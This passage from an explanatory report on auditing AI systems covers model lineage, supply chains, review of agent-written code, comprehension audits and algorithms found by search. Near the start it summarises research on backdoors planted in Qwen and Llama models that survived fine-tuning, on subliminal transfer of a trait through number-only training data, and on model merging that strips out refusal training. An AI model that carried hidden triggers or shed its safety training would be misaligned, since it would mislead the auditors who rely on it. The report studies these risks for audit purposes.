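An auditor wants a model's lineage because the model can inherit a flaw from an earlier one, and someone who tests only the later model may not know to look for it. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. An initial version of the model repeated false statements that Claude 3 had generated. Anthropic traced them to text by Claude 3 that it had collected from the web and used as training data by accident. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors in Qwen and Llama models. These hidden behaviours, each triggered by a particular input, remained after fine-tuning.

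In these cases, somebody who knew what to look for could have found the problem in the training data or the parent model. Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and largely repeat it:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
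2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights are public. An auditor who read every line of the student's training data would have seen only numbers.

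Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. The open-weight experiments used LoRA, a type of adapter whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the best rank varied by animal. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Its rate before training was 8.9%.

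Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for behaviour to spread. But they tested the mechanism on small open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to GPT-4o. These results give auditors reason to record which model generated any training data, and which fine-tuning method and rank the developer used. Auditors also have reason to test the lender's model with the system prompt the lender actually uses, since an inherited habit might not appear without it.

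Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a model derived from it by merging can lose some of that training. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse with models trained for other tasks, then tested the results on harmful requests from HarmBench. Models merged by simple averaging refused at most 25% of the requests. Models merged by task arithmetic refused 50% at the largest size, about 4 billion weights, but only 10% at the smallest. Methods that discard many of each source model's changes before combining the rest preserved the most refusals, possibly because the safety training was concentrated in a small part of the weights.

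The same study tried a procedure that chose which models to include based on accuracy. The merged models refused at most 23% of harmful requests, possibly because the procedure could drop the safety model whenever including it lowered accuracy. The search by Akiba and colleagues had a similar gap. Its evaluator rewarded only correct answers in Japanese, so any safety training in the source models could survive only by chance.

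*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) looked at a milder case, merging a tuned model with its own base model. As the base model's share rose, scores on a toxic language test got worse, while scores on a hazardous knowledge test barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a lender that chose the tuned version for its safeguards. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that plain merging produced a small but important set of failures, including technical hints in response to harmful prompts, and offers a method designed to preserve the safety training. With any of these methods, the auditor needs to test the merged model itself, because safety results for its source models don't carry over.

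### Supply chains as graphs

A family tree shows only models, but much of what shapes a model comes from elsewhere. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) use a directed graph that has a point for every component, including datasets as well as models. An arrow from A to B means that somebody used A to make B, and A is then called B's parent. A is an ancestor of B if a path of arrows leads from A to B.

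Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to define several problems precisely. One is that AI components don't stay separate when people combine them, so a faulty one can't simply be taken out like a car part. A merged weight of 0.65, for example, could have come from 0.8 and 0.2 or from countless other pairs. Another problem is that a developer usually knows a component's parents and perhaps its grandparents, but may not know that two more distant ancestors are connected. If the lender tests its model on a public set of letters, for instance, and a distant ancestor was trained on the same letters, the test score will be too high and the lender will have no reason to doubt it.

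Control is also spread along the chain, so a company near the top can make a change that nobody further down can undo. The graph can also contain loops, as when a model generates articles that its developer later collects to train the next version. Hopkins and colleagues found in experiments that explanations of a system's decisions became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a graph whose points are organisations instead of components, which makes it easier to see where many products depend on one supplier. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), cited by Hopkins and colleagues, studied how such chains affect accountability. Accountability is difficult partly because an auditor may not learn who introduced a fault five steps back, even if a company honestly answers every question about its own component and its direct suppliers. How the law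 divides duties among these companies is a separate matter.

Hong and colleagues drew such graphs by hand for 15 families of models, mostly from technical reports. They distinguished 13 kinds of dependency, including a model that filters another's training data and a model that grades another's answers. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some up to nine steps from the finished model. The largest graph, for the open model OLMo 3, had 681 components. Graphs of closed models were much smaller only because their makers disclose less, so a short list of ancestors doesn't show that a model has a simple history.

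OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of the restrictions in Llama's licence. But they used prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which included prompts from another dataset, Big-Math, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten some of those. Hong and colleagues call this a potential licence violation. A check of only OLMo 3's direct sources would have missed it.

### Bills of materials

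A bill of materials records this information in a form that software can check. Two formats widely used for ordinary software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI. As Jewitt and colleagues describe them, SPDX records a program's components with their licences and origins, and its AI extension adds datasets, models and the relationships between them. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence obligations, and can also include model-card information such as intended use and technical limitations.

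The ordinary software alone can make such a list very long. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects used to build and run AI systems. The projects named 4,664 direct dependencies, which brought in other packages, for a total of 11,508. That is too many to list by hand, but software can generate the list in minutes because each package names the packages it needs.

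Models rarely come with such complete declarations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied about 97,500 bills generated from models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had the fields that CycloneDX requires, and most of the basic facts about the component were present. The model-card fields were most often empty, including those for intended use, technical limitations and safety risks. A bill can therefore pass a format check and still omit what the auditor most needs. The study did not check whether the completed entries were true.

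Gaps multiply along a chain. Suppose the lender's model is the last of five components, and each has a 0.6 chance of adequate documentation, independently of the others. On average three of the five will have it, which sounds tolerable. But the chance that all five do is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. For a chain of nine components, it is about 1%. To have even odds of a complete record for five components, each would need a chance of about 87%.

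Real components are not independent. If the same careful developer made several of them, complete chains will be more common than calculated here. If all five were always either documented or undocumented together, 60% of chains would be complete. But Laufer and colleagues found that documentation decreases from parent to child, so a single rate of 0.6 may be too high for the later models. The example still shows how a supplier can accurately report that most of its components have documentation when hardly any of its products have a full history.

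Some things would be missing even from a complete list:

- The list gives a name for each component, but a supplier can change a rented model without changing its name.
- It usually doesn't cover what people feed into the model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) counts system prompts and retrieved documents among the ingredients of an AI system, and either can alter an answer as much as a change of model.
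- It doesn't record what one component assumes about another's behaviour. The lender's code might expect the model to reply with the single word "waive". If a new version replies in full sentences, the code may stop recognising requests, although every entry in the list is correct. Catching that is a task for a system integration audit of the kind that Davis and colleagues reviewed.

A false entry is harder to notice than a missing one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites proposals that developers digitally sign their models and attach signed statements of origin. A signature lets the auditor confirm who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher can still sign a false statement about the model's parent, but the auditor will know which publisher to ask about it.

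### Inferring a missing parent

Suppose the lender's model has no recorded parent, and the auditor suspects that it is a fine-tuned copy of a model whose licence forbids commercial use. The auditor can start with the configuration file, which accompanies most models and lists structural details such as the number of layers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses configuration files to fill in missing metadata. A match between the two models' files is consistent with descent but doesn't prove it, since two developers can train separate models with the same structure. A mismatch doesn't quite rule out descent, because a developer can add or remove layers.

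A statistical test can measure whether two models resemble each other more than unrelated models do. An auditor who has both models' files can compare their weights. If the lender only rents its model, the auditor can instead send both models the same few hundred prompts and count how often their answers match. The count alone is weak evidence that the models are related, because unrelated models will also agree on easy prompts.

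The auditor therefore needs a comparison group. Say she takes 99 similar models that she knows are unrelated to the suspected parent and measures how often each agrees with it. If the lender's model agrees with the suspected parent more often than all 99 do, either the two are related in some way or the lender's model is unrelated and ranked first by chance. An unrelated model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

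This rate applies to a single suspect. If the auditor has no suspect and tries 500 possible parents, she should expect about five false matches even if none of them is the real one. To keep the overall chance of a false match near 1%, she would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 for each candidate, which with this method would take about 50,000 comparison models per candidate. Narrowing the candidates first with metadata, configuration files and questions to the developer is far more practical.

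The test can also miss a real parent, especially after heavy fine-tuning or a merge. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by running the test on models with known parents. If it identifies the parent in 170 out of 200 cases, it misses 15% of parents for models like those. The miss rate may be higher for the lender's model if it was changed more heavily than they were.

A positive result doesn't show how the two models are related. One may descend from the other, both may descend from a third, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs. Comparing metadata may not identify the parent either. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent had more similar metadata than either had to the parent, so the closest match in a catalogue may well be a sibling. The auditor can report that the lender's model is probably related to the restricted one and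 give the test's error rates. To show that the licence applies, she would need evidence of how the developer made the model, such as training logs or a dated copy of the starting weights.

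## Reviewing code that arrives faster than people can read it

An auditor may know that a coding agent wrote the December rule but not whether anyone at the lender read it. Code review, in which somebody other than the author reads a pull request, is often the only time a person looks at the details of machine-written code. An approval in the records shows that somebody clicked a button, but the auditor still has to find out whether that person read the code.

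### What a review is meant to establish

A reviewer looks for defects, such as a fee charged twice. She also judges whether the change fits the rest of the system, since a function can work correctly and still duplicate one that the team already maintains. By reading the change, she also learns how it works. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding and team awareness among the purposes of review, alongside finding defects. Knowledge transfer matters more when an agent wrote the code. A human author normally understands her own change before review, but the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to understand it.

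A team has limited attention for all of this. An agent can produce the four hundred lines of the late-fee program in minutes, while an engineer might need an hour or more to read them properly. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, point out that even a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains why it is needed or how they tested it, because the reviewer then has to do that work herself. The 239 practitioners they surveyed were willing to spend time on agents' work, rather than reject it on principle, if the change was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. These are stated preferences, and people who are short of time may behave differently.

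### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

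The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, with colleagues in the same month as a comparison group to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Most of that gain built up with use, and some of their alternative methods gave smaller effects. Developers also chose when to start, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomised trial. But reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it.

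The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were active, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Percentages understate the change because the total was growing too. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and shows what the same number of active developers would have produced in April 2026:

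| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 44 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 98 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 67 |
| Total | 100 | 209 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about sixfold, from 11 to about 67 (32% of 209), although the review rate fell by less than a quarter. For the company as a whole, where volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number would rise from 11 to about 99.

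This arithmetic assumes that the starting shares describe the same months as the starting volume. He and colleagues measure growth in volume from January to April 2025, but they do not date the 89%. If people had reviewed only 85% of pull requests in early 2025, the increase in unreviewed ones would be smaller but still more than fourfold, from 15 to 67.

The top row is the best evidence that reviewers' attention was the limit. Reviewers commented on 44 pull requests, up from 39, so almost all the extra work passed with a silent approval or no human review. Individual records show the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month throughout, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but we can't tell which ones from the record.

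AI review covered many of the changes that people skipped. About 16% of pull requests had no AI review by the end, so at most 33 of the 209 had no review of any kind. These figures don't measure how useful the AI reviews were.

After the first human review, AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to be merged or closed than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Some of the delay may come from complexity that the comparison didn't capture.

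Pull requests with a written human review never fully returned to their earlier speed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved that year, but only because a larger share of changes merged without a written human review.

### What flat revert rates show

When a change causes trouble, a team can revert it by submitting another change that undoes it. If weaker review had let through a lot of bad code, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues found that reverts instead declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but many faults could still have gone undetected.

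The growing total is again part of the difficulty. The researchers' model implies that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold by April 2026 while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share of reverts fell but there were more of them to deal with. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If the lender merged the December rule in March, the rule could not affect any customer for nine months, and the revert rate would stay flat whether the rule was right or wrong.

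Bug fixes per developer rose faster than reverts, to 2.6 times their earlier level. This could mean new code contained more bugs, or that developers had more time to fix old ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-authored change. Developers were more likely to submit a fix in the same repository, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

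Academic studies that looked for other signs of poor quality have had mixed results. According to He and colleagues, an earlier study of the coding tool Cursor in open-source projects found that it increased speed in the short term and complexity in the long term. Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated code introduced technical debt, the shortcuts that make later changes harder. Popescu and colleagues found more churn in agent-written code, meaning developers changed it again more often. But in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, code written with AI help was no harder for developers to extend later.

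Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that generated code can contain insecure patterns. They also describe Haider and Zimmermann's study of 19,450 review comments on 3,177 agent-authored pull requests, in which security was a recurring concern. The comments show that reviewers catch some flaws, but not how many they miss.

An auditor who needs a defect rate for the lender's code will have to estimate it from a sample of the lender's changes. The findings above don't provide one, because complexity, technical debt and churn make software expensive to maintain but are not counts of faults, and the lender's agents and engineers may differ from those studied.

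### Review of agents' work on GitHub

Open-source projects publish their review records, so researchers can compare how people treat changes from agents with how they treat changes from other people. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from the AIDev collection, in repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had been reviewed only by AI tools, and a person had visibly taken part in 16%.

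The gap disappeared when the researchers compared agents' and humans' pull requests within the same repositories. People took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. So the low overall figure for agents seems to reflect which projects use agents more than a decision to accept their changes without review. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. An auditor who counts every comment as scrutiny will overestimate how much people evaluated the code.

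Some reviews leave no comments. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell whether anyone had read it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment, and this rule would have classified them as unreviewed.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) also started from AIDev but added a much larger set of human pull requests. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those a person submitted with an agent's help had no outside comment or review, compared with 19.8% of those submitted by people alone. The gap was widest for newcomers, defined as people with no earlier code in the project. About 87% of merged pull requests from newcomers working with AI had no outside feedback, compared with 23% from newcomers working alone. The researchers suggest that AI-assisted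 newcomers may have been doing easy tasks, but they did not test this.

By contrast, only 1.3% of pull requests submitted from an agent's own account closed without human feedback. Some of the difference between 79.0% and 1.3% may come from whose name was on the pull request. A developer's comments on an agent's work count as outside feedback if the agent submits it from its own account, but not if she submits it under her own name. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that people watch autonomous agents closely and ignore everyone else.

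Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work receives more independent review than humans' work if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she doesn't. In their data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. An auditor has good reason not to count her, because she chose the task and may share whatever misunderstanding went into the request.

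The same study found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the company's falling review rate, or with a study by Yu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Open-source maintainers may have become more cautious about agents while the company, which had a target to meet, became less so. The studies also differ in their samples and counting rules, which may explain part of the disagreement.

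*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of merged pull requests with traces of AI and 78.8% of those without. These figures give every pull request equal weight, so a few very busy projects can dominate them. Weighting projects by their number of core contributors instead almost removes the gap, with rates of 78.1% and 78.2%. The first pair of figures is more useful for estimating how much unread code exists, and the second for judging whether a typical contributor's project treats AI-assisted work differently.

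The researchers also found that comments had become sparser. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 for changes without traces of AI and 1.4 for changes with them, partly because changes had become much longer. Some of the lines were in files that software generates automatically and nobody would normally read. The number of comments on each change fell less, by about a quarter. The paper's monthly totals work out at about 1.4 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without AI.

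The lender's auditor can avoid much of this confusion by stating how she counted. She might report that 70% of last year's changes were approved by someone other than the person who gave the agent its task, and that half of those approvals included a written comment. She should also give both figures by lines of code, since one unread change of four thousand lines may matter more than fifty short ones.

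### Whether anyone understands the code

A person can approve or even request code without understanding it. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin studied part of this problem through randomised experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that in these experiments, using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average.

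These experiments involved people learning something new, so they are relevant to the lender if its engineer approved fee code written with a library she had never used. They don't show that an experienced engineer fails to understand a routine change in a system she knows well. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee on heavy use of agents: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". This describes what a comprehension audit should detect, but one person's account can't show how common the experience is.

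The audit they propose resembles the oral examination of a thesis. They designed it for companies at the forefront of AI research, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a contribution, meaning a piece of work with a definite purpose for which somebody is accountable. It may include hundreds of commits.
2. She studies the code, tests and decision records, and prepares questions without telling the team.
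3. She summons the people who directed the work and accepted its results. The notice is too short for them to learn the code from scratch.
4. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they explain what the work does, why it has its present design, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to produce answers.
5. She grades their understanding as it was when they approved the work, and writes a report that they can appeal.

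The team must show a deep understanding of the design, what the code does, and how it made its decisions. It needs only good familiarity with the results and their analysis. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands. No one person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important point.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and fail, and one critical gap is enough for a fail. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap. A whole unit can lose its authority to release software if it fails repeatedly. The proposal protects individuals from discipline or bad performance reviews, partly so they have less reason to bluff.

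A fictional example in the paper shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a program that tests different versions of an AI model and promotes the one with the best score. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any test that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in missing scores with the median of the completed tests, so a version whose test stopped early could still be promoted. The team fails the audit, even though its automated checks had passed and somebody had reviewed every pull request.

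At the lender, the auditor could ask the manager and the engineer why the rule applies only in December, and what happens to a payment that is due on 31 December and arrives on 1 January. If neither of them can answer, she has found a gap in their understanding of the rule that the approval record could not show.

A pass wouldn't show that the rule was right. In a second fictional example, a team passes even though its analysis is flawed, because the engineer can explain what he did and recognises the weakness when the auditor points it out.

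Nobody has tried the method yet, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the grading criteria are immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. This excludes the time auditors need to learn how the company works. The results could be ambiguous, because finding few gaps might mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was bad at exposing ignorance.

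### Choosing what to read

An auditor cannot cover every change with comprehension audits or careful reading, so she has to pick changes either at random or by how likely they seem to cause harm.

Suppose the lender merged 10,000 changes last year and 1% of them, or 100, are faulty. The auditor reads 500 at random. The chance that her sample includes at least one faulty change is

1 − (1 − fault rate)^(sample size) = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

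Her random sample will almost certainly include at least one faulty change, which is enough to show her that a problem exists. But on average it will contain only 5 of the 100, and the other 95 will remain among the changes she didn't read.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one drops to about 92%, and she will find two or three on average. The December rule is the sort of fault she might miss, because the code is clear and only its purpose is in doubt.

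A reviewer who finds no faults in 500 changes can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of changes are faulty, assuming she would have spotted any fault. As many as 60 in 10,000 changes could still be faulty.

The same arithmetic applies to comprehension audits, but each one takes far longer. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. At 52 hours each, these would take about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of one person's full-time work. Random selection is therefore practical for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but for rarer failures the researchers recommend looking for warning signs.

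Choosing changes by risk can find many more faults for the same effort. Say 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 changes affect fees, payments or access to accounts, and these include 60 of the 100 faulty ones. If the auditor reads 500 of these 1,000, she can expect her sample to include 30 faulty changes, compared with 5 if she chose 500 at random from all 10,000. Within the riskier group, she might start with changes nobody reviewed, long changes approved without comment, and changes nobody can give a reason for. She might also check any team whose output has tripled while its review comments have become fewer.

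This approach is weak because it depends on her idea of risk. She would learn nothing about the 9,000 changes she had classed as safe, 40 of which are faulty. She also could not use the 6% fault rate in her sample to describe the whole codebase, where the true rate is 1%.

She could partly address this by reading 400 of the risky changes and a random 100 of the rest. She would expect 24 of the 400 to be faulty, and probably none of the 100, because only about one in 225 of the less risky changes is faulty. If several of the 100 were faulty, she would know that her idea of risk was wrong. She should draw the 100 with a random number generator and keep the list, so that nobody can suspect her of choosing the easy ones.

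## Reading an algorithm that an automated search produced

The rule that the search produced for ordering the lender's overnight jobs is only a few lines long, so it would easily pass code review. In a comprehension audit, the engineer who ran the search could explain how he scored the candidates but not why the rule multiplies the size of certain jobs by 0.37. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender can rely on the rule has to work from the code, the evaluator and whatever the engineer saved from the search.

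### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that improves a program by generating variants and building on those that score well. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
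2. AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent, usually as passages to find and text to replace them with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can begin with small, easy tests so that poor candidates fail cheaply.
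5. The new program enters the database with its scores. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but the database also keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

AlphaEvolve then repeats steps 2 to 5, often thousands of times. The language model may write a short justification above its edits, but whether a program is kept depends on its scores. A change can therefore last for a different reason from the one in the justification.

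Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, so auditors can now expect to find algorithms produced by automated search in ordinary companies. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* reports that the payments company Klarna explored about 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled its training speed for machine-learning models. It notes that all the figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Customers run the evaluator on their own computers while Google's service generates the candidates, so an auditor has to get the evaluator from the customer.

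### A scheduling rule at Google

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign each incoming job to a machine. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are idle, and those cores are then stranded because no further job can use them. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for assigning jobs that would reduce this waste, starting from the one Google already used.

For each machine with room for the job, the rule takes the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use (c) and the share of its free memory (m). It then calculates

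score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, which is the one closest to zero. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| D | 2 | 8 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

The two ratios penalise imbalance because they add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they are not. Machine B scores worst, which makes sense because the job would leave it with 18 free cores but only 2 GB of memory, so another job of the same kind would not fit.

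The other two terms are harder to account for. They give better scores to emptier machines, so D ranks below A and C even though the job would fill D exactly and leave no resources stranded. Best Fit, a common older rule, does the reverse and puts each item in the fullest place that can hold it. Novikov and colleagues don't explain the difference. The mix of jobs that Google runs may justify it, but the formula doesn't show why.

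Google's evidence that the rule works is fairly strong, though Google made all the measurements itself. During the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical records of jobs and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winner on recent records that the search had not used, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

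Google could have used deep reinforcement learning instead, which trains a neural network by trial and reward. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose AlphaEvolve partly because code has advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Code does seem to have these advantages over a neural network. If Borg sends a job to an unexpected machine, an engineer can work out the scores by hand and see which term made the difference. Reading the formula also reveals a possible fault. If a job requests no memory, m is zero and c/m divides by zero, so an auditor can ask whether Borg ever passes such a job to the rule.

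The design also limits the harm a bad rule could do. Borg first excludes machines that can't run the job, and the rule only ranks the rest. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

An engineer who can predict where one job will go may still not know why the whole fleet wastes less, or whether it would keep wasting less if the jobs changed. The white paper describes the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so another company could read all seven lines of the code without learning whether the rule would help it.

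### Readable rules that experts struggled to explain

The best test of DeepMind's claim comes from rules that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, found for a similar problem called online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin of fixed capacity while using as few bins as possible. FunSearch's creators said that its programs tended to be interpretable, and Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tried to interpret the bin-packing ones in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*.

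One rule for packing items of size 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150 is a list of if-then statements. Herrmann and Pallez found that several of the statements never affect the result. The rest place an item in a bin where it would leave a gap of 7 or less or, if there is none, in the first bin where it would leave more than 21. They suggest that this works because no item is smaller than 20. A gap of 15, for example, can never be filled, so it is better to leave either a tiny gap or room for another item. This explanation depends on the item sizes, which the code doesn't mention.

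It also suggests where the rule might fail, since leaving room for later items only helps if enough of them arrive. The rule, which FunSearch evolved on problems with 120 items, did worse on average than Best Fit when there were fewer than about 90.

The second rule was much harder to interpret, although it is only a few lines long. One line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez had to give up on the code and study the rule's decisions item by item. They found that it usually opens a new bin unless an item fits exactly or would leave a gap of more than about 20. That threshold does not appear in the code, and the description is only approximate. They concluded that they had needed the same methods they would have used on a black box.

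In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested both rules, three others found by search and five designed by people on a wider range of problems, 6,064 in all from 12 collections. Best Fit came first overall and the list of if-then statements came second. The harder rule came last on every collection, although it had beaten Best Fit on the kind of problem used to find it. Nobody could have predicted this result by checking that the code was short and readable.

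### How much people have recovered

An auditor can learn a great deal about some search-made algorithms and very little about others, depending mainly on what form the result takes.

DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for short sequences of processor instructions that sort three, four or five numbers. An auditor can check such a routine completely if it only compares and moves numbers, because its behaviour then depends only on their order. Five numbers can arrive in 120 different orders, or 541 if some may be equal. A routine that sorts all 541 correctly will sort any five numbers, and the auditor doesn't need to know why it works.

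*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers translated the routines into C++ and had them accepted into a widely used standard library. The routines were up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. An auditor should run the exhaustive test on the compiled library, since the translation could have introduced an error.

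The researchers also claimed that no program shorter than their 17-instruction one could sort three numbers. Proving this required ruling out roughly 10^32 possible programs, far more work than checking one program on a few hundred inputs. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gave two counterexamples to the claim. Neri's result doesn't cast doubt on whether the published routine sorts correctly.

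Lion is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it by automated search and described it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They simplified the program the search produced by removing statements that had no effect, then some mathematical functions whose removal did not reduce performance. The result fits in a few lines. Gradients show how the error changes with each weight. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, blends it with the current gradient, and uses only the sign of the result, so each weight moves up or down by the same amount, apart from a small pull towards zero.

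This described what Lion did but not fully why it worked. Later in 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues developed a theory in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, showing that the pull towards zero makes Lion minimise the error while keeping every weight within a fixed limit. Such a theory would have been much harder to develop from the original cluttered code.

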